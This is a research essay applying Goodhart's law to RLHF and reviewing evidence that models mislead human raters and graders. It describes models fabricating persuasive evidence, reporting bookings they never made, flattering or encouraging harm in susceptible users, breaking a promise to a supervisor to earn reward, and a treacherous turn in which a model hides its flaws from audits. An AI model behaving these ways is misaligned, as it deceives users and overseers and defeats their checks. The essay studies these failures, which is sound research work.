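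Manheim and Garrabrant call this case adversarial misalignment and give a small model of it. In the notation used for raters, the agent first selects answers by W · X, and the developer then selects among them by approval, V + X. Suppose that all answers are equally good, that W and X are each +1 or −1, and that the four combinations are equally common. The agent proposes only answers for which W · X is +1. Half of these serve its goal and are rated too high, and the other half harm its goal and are rated too low, so on average the agent gains nothing from its selection alone. But the developer then keeps the answers with high approval, all of which serve the agent's goal. Without the agent's selection, only half of the answers with high approval would serve it.

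They add a second group of cases, named after a story from colonial India. British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the conflict by paying the agent for the metric:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric.

The agent then raises the metric by some means that the regulator overlooked. Its old goal need not conflict with the regulator's at all.

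RLHF fits this description almost by design, because the developer rewards the policy for approval and training finds features, such as agreement, that raise approval in ways the developer did not intend. Where training only selects among answers the policy could already write, the closest match is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent's selection produces extremal failures or worsens regressional ones. Training with a KL penalty also resembles their formula, since the best policy adds a multiple of the reward to the starting policy's log-probabilities, which take the place of the old goal. But a tendency to write certain answers is not a goal, so a policy that has only tendencies does not meet Garrabrant's original definition, however badly it misleads raters.

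Gao and colleagues define an adversarial policy by its behavior rather than its goals. It must actively manipulate the proxy, a phrase they leave undefined. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) offer useful terms in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. In a causal diagram, a path then runs from the system's action through the person's state to the reward. RLHF always contains such a path, because a reply affects what the rater believes and her beliefs affect the score.

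They say a system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. A system can have an incentive without intent, since it may have had too little data or training to act on the incentive. They also discuss covertness (whether the person is unaware of the influence) and harm, but don't settle on one definition of manipulation. If "actively" in Gao and colleagues' definition means with intent, the definition excludes habits that training has merely reinforced.

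Usage has also become much looser. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the label to any optimizer that actively exploits the gap between proxy and true objective. One of its examples is a model that learned to be agreeable from RLHF, a case in which "the training signal itself acts as the adversary."

### Whether the agent is the policy or its training

This last idea has some merit. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will go left once it learns that someone has moved the cheese. A thermostat will not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. The paper therefore counts the reinforcement learning process as an agent,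 but generally not the frozen policy that results.

RLHF training counts as an agent that pursues approval because it would produce short answers if raters preferred them. But if pursuing approval makes training the rater's adversary, every RLHF run is adversarial from the first step, and calling a run adversarial doesn't distinguish it from any other.

A language model can also adapt after training, because its prompt can contain information about the rater. Whether a frozen policy is itself an agent when it deals with raters is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

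### Five models and a hurried rater

Suppose five models answer the programmer whose script runs out of memory, and the rater again has five minutes for each reply.

A model might add three paragraphs of background to everything it writes because training rewarded length, even when the prompt warns that the rater dislikes long answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a similar habit in programming: a model might always mark difficult tests to be skipped without ever reasoning about reward. They distinguish such reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, and either can occur without the other.

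Another model praises every question and calls every theory plausible. It belongs in the same category as the padding model unless it flatters because it expects a higher score. Flattery looks more like manipulation than padding does because it works on the rater's feelings, but a model can flatter everyone alike without any beliefs about them.

A more attentive model infers that the programmer distrusts the database library and that the rater probably does too, and it adapts its reply to those beliefs. Good teachers also adapt to what their listeners believe. If the model changes only its explanation, there may be no rating error, but changing the diagnosis produces one. Even then, the model may have learned to agree without any plan to raise its score, as may a policy that misleads only susceptible users. Representing the rater is necessary but not sufficient for deliberately exploiting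 her.

Suppose a planning model predicts that the rater will read the summary, look up one claim and never run the code, so it polishes the summary and doesn't fix the memory fault. This is clearly active manipulation, but whether it meets the definition in *Goodhart Taxonomy* depends on whether approval counts as a different goal. Garrabrant's agent has a goal, W, that approval helps it achieve. This model's goal is approval itself, so W is the same as the proxy, U. Including this case still seems natural, because the model's goal conflicts with the developer's wherever approval and quality diverge.

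The last model gives excellent, honest replies while people are rating it, so that the developer will release it. After release, it puts vulnerabilities into users' code. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives this pattern, the "treacherous turn", as an example of adversarial Goodhart, where V is doing what people want forever, U is doing it in training, and W is the system's later goal. Yet the rating error may be zero for every reply that anyone rated. In that case, the developer went wrong by treating those ratings as evidence about replies that nobody had rated. The model has manipulated the proxy only if "proxy" includes the developer's inference from rated replies to unrated ones.

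| Model | *Goodhart Taxonomy* | Manheim and Garrabrant | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pads by habit | No | Cobra effect, if training is the agent | No |
| Flatters everyone | No | Cobra effect, if training is the agent | No |
| Adapts to the rater's beliefs | Only if it has a goal other than quality | Cobra effect, if approval drives the adaptation | Only if it adapts in order to score well |
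| Plans what the rater will miss | Yes, if approval counts as a different goal | Cobra effect, with the policy as the agent | Yes |
| Seeks approval to get deployed | Yes | Adversarial misalignment | Only if the proxy includes predictions about later behavior |

A model can acquire the last kind of goal without anyone intending it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a rich enough space of policies may find one that is itself an optimizer, with an objective different from the one used in the search. If that policy comes to understand the training process, it may try to score well only so that training will preserve it.

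### How an adversary uses the other variants

Manheim and Garrabrant say that agents produce Goodhart effects by following any of the earlier patterns. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) shows how this works for random error. In one of his models, a victim selects on a noisy measure of quality. An opponent who prefers low quality can see how noisy the measure is in each case, so they steer the victim towards the noisiest cases.

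For example, suppose a developer keeps only answers that a rater scores above 3, and each score is the answer's quality plus a random error that averages zero. For plain answers of quality 0, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so about one in 740 passes. An opponent submits worse answers, of quality −1, but writes them so confusingly that the errors have a standard deviation of 3, and one in 11 passes. The opponent succeeds by submitting answers on which the rater's errors vary more, without changing their average.

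An adversary can also exploit extremal failures. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that manipulating a few options with extreme proxy values is easier than manipulating all of them. An adversary can cause causal failures too, by changing the rater's beliefs or the stored ratings. "Adversarial" thus describes who produces the error and why, rather than a statistical pattern distinct from the other three.

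Whether a model counts as an adversary still matters for choosing a defense. Suppose a rater checks 70 of the 100 lines in a reply. If she picks the lines at random, she misses a flaw 30 percent of the time, and four raters who pick independently all miss it less than 1 percent of the time. If all four read the first 70 lines, they all miss a randomly placed flaw 30 percent of the time, but a model that plans ahead can put the flaw on line 85, where they will always miss it. Random checks catch accidental and planned flaws equally often, as long as the model cannot predict which lines will be checked. *Goodhart Taxonomy* similarly suggests keeping the proxy secret, though Garrabrant doubts that this would work against a superintelligent adversary.

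### Whether the category is too broad

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is much broader than the others, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the regressional and extremal categories are defined in terms of statistics. When categories are defined in different terms, it is hard to show that they do not overlap and that together they cover every case.

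The essay mostly withdraws the complaint about different terms, because no single formalism seems to capture Goodhart's law. It also accepts the adversarial category as useful but proposes dividing it further. One division separates rewards whose maximum is in the wrong place from rewards that have misleading slopes elsewhere. For instance, a tax that rises from 10 to 15 percent of a person's whole income at some threshold penalizes people just below the threshold for earning slightly more. The essay also raises the question of whether an agent that deceives its principal with corrupted reports belongs in the same group as executives who inflate their company's earnings.

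In a comment on the essay, Manheim conceded that the adversarial variant was less clear than the others. His main reply was that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This answers the worry about overlap well, because a failure can be both extremal and adversarial: "extremal" describes how approval stopped tracking quality, and "adversarial" describes what caused this.

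It also weakens the claim that the four mechanisms are of the same kind. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the taxonomy as separating harmless drift from optimization that seeks out the gap between the proxy and the goal, but treats that gap as a property of the proxy, not of the optimizer's intent. Both points seem right. A rater who never runs code will miss the same fault whether it was introduced accidentally or deliberately.

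A model's intent matters once the developer repairs the measure. If raters start running the code, a frozen model that pads by habit will keep padding, while a planning model that learns of the change can immediately move its omissions to the documentation. Retraining makes this difference less clear because it will also lead the first model to exploit the next thing raters miss, but this requires new ratings. The adversarial category is therefore worth keeping for policies that adapt to the rater on their own. A cobra effect that arises only through training is better described by the statistical variant it produces.

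### Evidence that a model acts on its picture of the rater

A model that acts on beliefs about its rater should behave differently when those beliefs change. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines intention through an agent's reasons for its choice, and shows how to infer a language model's intentions from its behavior.

The obvious experiment is to state the rater's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize this as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change the model's beliefs through further training instead. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which state that an automated grader rewards some feature *f* while the developer or users want the opposite.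 Another copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

(rate of *f* when the grader wants it) − (rate of *f* when the other party wants it).

The documents must contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's. A model that learned only that graders like a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities-focused training, which included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the job without it. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty, a 68-fold difference in odds. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, and the odds differed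 by a factor of about two.

A fixed habit of breaking promises cannot explain the late version's result, because the two copies differed only in the documents they were given. The researchers acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the documents could have contributed. But in a check on short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority they had trained each of three other models to satisfy.

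These graders were automated. A version for human raters could teach one copy of the model that raters run the code but skip the explanation, and another that they read the explanation but never run the code. It would also teach both copies that users need the code and the explanation to be right. If each copy's flaws moved to the part it was taught raters don't check, the model would resemble the planning model above.

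Written reasoning is weaker evidence because models do not always write down what they act on. OpenAI reported in a 2026 post that, over part of its capabilities training, o3 came to reason more about how its tasks were graded or overseen. But in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of o3 transcripts and final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so some of those actions came without any such reasoning.

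Models may also write reasons that did not cause their actions. The essay *RL creates split personas* points out that a well-behaved model is very unlikely to announce that it will do something bad, so training has little chance to reinforce such a statement. Training can more easily reinforce an excuse, such as the claim that the user really wants a shortcut. Talk about what a grader wants could be another such excuse.

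Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread translated this activity into plain language and found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. But finding a representation does not show that the model uses it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activity, could tell evaluation from deployment better than chance but did not reliably predict when the model would mention being tested.

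Altering the representation gives stronger evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5 in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. If suppressing a model's representation of a human rater lowered her approval but not the quality of the model's output, that would be good evidence that the model had been using that representation to exploit her.

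None of these tests would distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it in order to get deployed. *RL creates split personas* quotes a description of a model that takes harmful or deceptive actions when it expects them to earn reward in the current episode, but appears well behaved when grading is not salient and shows no sign of longer-term aims. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* reports finding no hostile persona in a model's reasoning when the model took misaligned actions. Both observations suggest a model that pursues the grade itself, although a model with longer-term aims would have reason to hide them.

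Checking more answers does not necessarily help catch sabotage. If a model sabotaged one answer in 10,000 at random, careful checks of 10,000 answers would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one case. But a model that sabotages answers only when it correctly infers that nobody will check them would pass an audit of any size.

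## Experiments and incidents in which approval parted from quality

The clearest tests of whether a model acts on its beliefs about a grader have used automated graders. Evidence about human raters is less direct and comes mainly from experiments that compared people's approval with a separate measure of quality, and from chatbots trained on their users' reactions.

### Raters with three minutes or ten

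Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks with known answers and checked whether people could still tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In QuALITY, a reading test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Freelancers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a model wrote a Python program. Students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

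For QuALITY, the researchers used two reward models. One learned from an earlier study's human judgments of answers and arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For APPS, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests per program. The correlation between this reward and raters' judgments was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

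| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the increases of 24.1 points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS. The raters also made at least as much effort after training. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

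On QuALITY, both the earlier model and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the earlier model sometimes defended both answers. On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests but every test the rater wrote. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent, and the rater caught its error.

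If raters err independently and all wrong answers are equally convincing, the rates in the first row of the table imply that a majority of three raters would approve 37 percent of wrong answers before training, which is fewer than a single rater would approve, but 72 percent after training, which is more.

### What the reward model could not see

Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF produces this effect. In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the QuALITY reward models scored each answer and argument without seeing the passage. The models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

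The policy also received only a short part of the passage during training, fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified about 88 percent of them as lacking enough information to identify the correct answer. Such a policy can do little to raise its reward except argue better for whichever answer it picks. When the critics repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 percent of the time.

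The critics then corrected one of the three settings, QuALITY with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose above 70 percent, compared with about 50 percent in the original experiment. In another run they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. Access to the passage seems to explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the new model or the new prompts must explain why the decline disappeared. They did not test those two changes separately.

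In a response published with the critique, the original team said they had deliberately used flawed reward models to simulate supervisors who cannot check a long article in the time available. They said they had neither told the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software also truncates inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid truncation. They accepted that people may disagree about what counts as unintended deception, but stood by their claim.

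Their defense applies better to the reward model than to the policy. Hurried raters who do not read the passage do reward plausibility. Their haste affects which answers earn approval, but it does not limit the information available to the model. A model that had read the passage could often have given an answer that was both correct and persuasive.

A control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports part of their interpretation. When they rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled raters far less often. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the increase in how persuasive wrong answers were. The experiment does not show whether developers' usual rewards are equally flawed.

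The critique also has limits. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so they did not measure whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. If accuracy rose from 50 to 72 percent while raters' approval of wrong answers rose from 47 to 70 percent, as in the original, the share of answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from about 23 to 20 percent, even though raters would catch a smaller share of the errors. On APPS, they found that the training set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the APPS result.

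The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on plausibility can make people with limited time approve more wrong answers, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where the model usually has the information it needs to answer correctly.

### Which variants fit the misled raters

Random rating error explains little of this result. The people who judged the final outputs had not supplied the training ratings, so no individual rater's chance errors carried over from training to the final judgments. If ordinary random error had been the only problem, correctness would have risen along with approval.

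Extremal Goodhart fits because the raters' usual checks worked better on the earlier model's outputs than on the trained model's. Causal Goodhart also fits because training improved the arguments without improving the answers. Researchers could separate the two by drawing many outputs from the earlier model and keeping those the reward model scores highest. If these misled raters as much as the trained model's outputs did, selection alone would be enough to cause the failure. If they misled raters much less, the change in how the model writes would more likely be the cause.

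Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict the raters' tests, which would point to the adversarial variant. But a program that passes two easy tests will probably pass other easy tests too, whether or not the model predicted them. One could check by teaching the trained model, without further reward, that raters had switched to large inputs. If its errors then moved to cases that large inputs do not reveal, the model would be using predictions of the raters' tests.

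The researchers also tried a probe of internal activity. It worked well on a model trained to insert flaws into programs but did little better than chance on their own model. Perhaps their model had no internal representation of deceiving anyone, or had one that this probe could not detect.

### Simulated users and a failed booking

Training on user feedback can also raise approval without raising quality. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explored this using language models that played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations that had earned especially good or bad ratings.

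The study used four environments. In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. In a booking task, the model's booking tool failed, but users could not see the error. In another environment, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later gave better ratings if they did it and enjoyed it. In the last, users wanted the model to agree with their political views.

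Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and violence, reported bookings it had not made, left out the risks of smoking and endorsed extreme political opinions. Training also made Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters substantially more harmful.

These results depend on how the researchers told the simulated users to rate. The researchers acknowledge that the smoking environment is unrealistic and that it is implausible for every user in a therapy-style conversation to reward harmful encouragement. They therefore repeated the therapy-style experiment with only 2 percent of users susceptible. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while treating the rest appropriately.

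The rarity of susceptible users gives little protection if a policy can identify them. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement gets a reward of +1 from them and −1 from anyone else. A policy that cannot tell users apart averages −0.96 for encouraging everyone, so training makes that behavior less likely. But if the prompt reveals which users are susceptible, encouraging them gets +1 whatever their share of the population. A smaller share gives training fewer examples to learn from, but doesn't change which behavior gets the highest reward. In the experiment, the prompts described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that targeting still emerged when the prompts did not call these users gullible.

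The safeguards had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the total, reduced harmful behavior only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which would have misled a developer who relied on them. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and talked users out of travelling instead. Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the trained models' behavior, especially when it affected few users.

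The environments fit different variants. Users approve of the false booking confirmation because they lack information, as raters did when the robot hand appeared to grasp a ball, so the extremal label is useful here. If this diagnosis is correct, showing users the error message should remove most of their approval. In the smoking environment, the advice changes what users do and feel before they rate, so the causal label fits. Raters who read the same conversation but had not acted on the advice should then give lower ratings.

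The targeted encouragement looks adversarial because the model treats susceptible people differently, but training could have produced it as a fixed response to certain descriptions. One test would be to teach the trained model, without new ratings, that gullible users now prefer honest advice, and see whether it stops encouraging harm. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so its stated reasons do not show which explanation is right.

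### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

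Suppose a flattering answer loses half a point on the main signal but gains one point from users' ratings. With weights of 0.9 on the main signal and 0.1 on the ratings, the answer loses 0.35 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.1, so training begins to favor flattery even though neither signal has changed.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live traffic) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI put more weight on the users' approval than on the testers' unease and launched the model. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous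 version on Monday.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Both accounts are OpenAI's own interpretation and include neither figures for the A/B test nor results from a version trained without the thumbs signal, so they don't establish how much that signal contributed. The incident does show that users can approve of a model its developer soon judges unfit to keep.

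The most natural explanation is that training amplified users' shared liking for agreement, as in Shapira and colleagues' model. But the extremal variant may also have contributed if flattery pleased people in a short test and bothered them after several days. Repeated ratings from the same users would distinguish these explanations. Falling approval would indicate that the test was too short. If approval stayed high while independent reviewers found the advice harmful, a lasting shared bias would explain it better. Neither explanation requires the model to have had beliefs about its raters.

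OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's statement that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds. It also mentions independent studies that found improvements in later models. A popular chatbot can therefore be trained without a strong tendency towards sycophancy.

### Training on heart reactions

An experiment at Meta provides figures that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. They then added its prediction, at one of three weights, to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each resulting chatbot on at least a million prompts from real users.

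| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons, so it is not an independent measure of quality. But it does show that responses can please users more while scoring lower on a model of the annotators' preferences.

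The chatbots had become more cheerful, and the one with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The two chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Reply length hardly changed, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain the increase in hearts.

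The goodbyes look like causal Goodhart, since a satisfied user may end a conversation and leave a heart, but an early goodbye does not make anyone satisfied. However, Han and colleagues do not report whether users gave hearts to the unnecessary goodbyes. If users did not, the goodbyes raised only the hearts predicted by the model, not the hearts users gave. Adding goodbyes to randomly chosen replies would show which happened. If hearts increased but satisfaction did not, the flaw would be in users' approval itself.

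Some of the 28 percent increase in hearts may also reflect real improvement, because users may want a warmer tone in casual conversation. Users gave hearts to only about one reply in 1,000 at baseline, so the increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Training on this signal changed the chatbot's tone for everyone, including the great majority who never reacted.

### Accuracy and approval in studies with real people

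Approval can also favor a less accurate model when nobody has trained it on ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested it without these instructions. On a benchmark where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9 percent accuracy, the ordinary version with 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7 percent. All four versions did about equally well on questions without such pressure.

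Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 3.66 on average for respect and 3.76 for satisfaction. The strongly sycophantic version averaged 4.47 for respect, and the ordinary version averaged 4.41 for satisfaction. Ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

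This doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. Participants discussed matters of opinion, so they had little chance to notice a loss of accuracy. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so participants may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. Testing an objective version that disagreed as warmly as the ordinary one agreed would separate these explanations.

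Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic responses higher and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the sycophantic chatbot again. The research later appeared in *Science* with 2,405 participants. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, sycophantic responses reduced people's willingness to apologize or resolve a conflict by up to 28 percent, and a neutral, machine-like tone did not remove the effect. This suggests that tone is not the whole explanation.

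However, too much flattery can lower approval. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated responses, ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic, to personal and work conflicts. Neutral or affirmative responses were rated higher than critical ones, but ratings fell once responses became sycophantic. Participants recognized the most sycophantic responses as such, which suggests that subtler agreement is the greater risk for training.

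*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants and a check of 466,769 factual claims made by 19 models. Training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and prompting by as much as 27 percent. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The study measured changes in belief rather than ratings, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that optimizing a model's effect on people can reduce accuracy. If persuaded people also gave lower ratings to later corrections, that would be evidence of causal Goodhart.

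### Paid annotators and users

Paid annotators usually judge answers under a developer's instructions and have no personal stake in them. Users mostly judge answers to their own questions and may want to hear that they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three public datasets that differ in who judged the answers. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena has votes from real users, and Community Alignment has choices by recruited annotators in five countries.

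An AI grader judged how strongly each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The table gives, in percentage points, the chance that the preferred answer was the more validating one minus the chance that it was the less validating one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
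| Contested moral claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, crowdworkers favored validation slightly more than users did. But for invalid moral claims, users strongly preferred validation, crowdworkers weakly preferred it, and recruited annotators slightly preferred responses without it. When the stakes were higher, the preference for validation grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

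This agrees with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that independent raters would produce less sycophantic models, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the raters' role may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner test would have the same people rate answers to their own claims and to strangers' claims.

Users also reveal more about themselves than annotators usually do, though annotators who hold the conversation themselves reveal just as much. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. But it can adapt to a user during a conversation. Information about a user can increase sycophancy even without training on that user's ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate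 agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

Ratings from deployed systems suggest that users' immediate approval can conflict with their longer-term interests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had the potential to severely distort a user's beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them. But people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Asking users to rate the same conversations again a month later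 would show whether their approval lasts.

Annotators' judgments can also be noisy. The paid participants in Wu's study agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 percent of the time. Annotators also rarely learn how an answer turned out. The programmer with the memory fault can run the repaired script on his large file, but the five-minute rater cannot. His rating is better evidence than hers if he gives it after running the script. If he clicks thumbs-up right after reading the reply, he has checked no more than she has, and he also has his own suspicion about the database library to defend.

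## Which variant dominates as optimization gets stronger

Most experiments with people compare a model only before and after training, so they show that approval and quality can diverge but not at what optimization strength each Goodhart variant takes effect. The mechanisms suggest an order. Regressional loss and shared bias should act from the first step, because ordinary answers already contain lucky errors and overrated cues. Extremal failure should come later, when optimization reaches unusual answers. Adversarial failure should depend on the policy's capabilities rather than on how far training has moved it. Testing this order requires measurements at many levels of optimization strength, which Gao and colleagues were the first to attempt systematically.

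### Two curves

In their experiment, a "gold" reward model played the rater. With d = √KL, its score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-*n*,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. (This β is not the weight on reward that has the same letter elsewhere.) α mainly sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve later bends down.

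The best-of-*n* curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 at about 6 nats and falls to zero at 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, so it declines more gradually.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trial. They settled on the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and correctly predicted the curve up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold for very small d, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse. Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted reward models of every size.

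The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23. Among 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, its highest-scoring answer was a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole definition above "A sponge", although few people would prefer it.

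### What α and β measure

Regressional loss alone would not bend the curve of quality against d. In the earlier example of one noisy rater whose errors vary as much as quality does, the chosen answer's quality is close to 0.93d at every *n* from 4 to 1,000, and its score is close to 1.86d. Both lines are straight, and the difference between their slopes is the regressional loss. Gao and colleagues use the same reasoning to attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to regressional loss, and the β term mostly to the extremal variant.

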